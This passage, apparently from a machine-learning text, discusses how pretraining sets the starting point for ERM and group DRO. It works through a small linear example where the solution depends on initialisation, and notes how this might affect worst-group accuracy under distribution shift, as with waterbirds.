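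ResNet-50 and BERT are small by the standards of 2026, so results with them may not carry over to current models. The theory of Zhai and colleagues suggests how pretraining could matter more than the choice of weights. In the example with two training examples and three coefficients, training from zero always leads to (2, −1, 1). If the coefficients start at (1, 1, −1) instead, both ERM and group DRO reach (3, 0, 0), because the solution depends on the starting point as well as the examples. Pretraining supplies a different starting point, and Zhai and colleagues list it among the promising ways to improve performance under distribution shift. Whether it helps the worst group depends on what the model learned in pretraining. A model that already associates waterbirds with water may start closer to the wrong solution.
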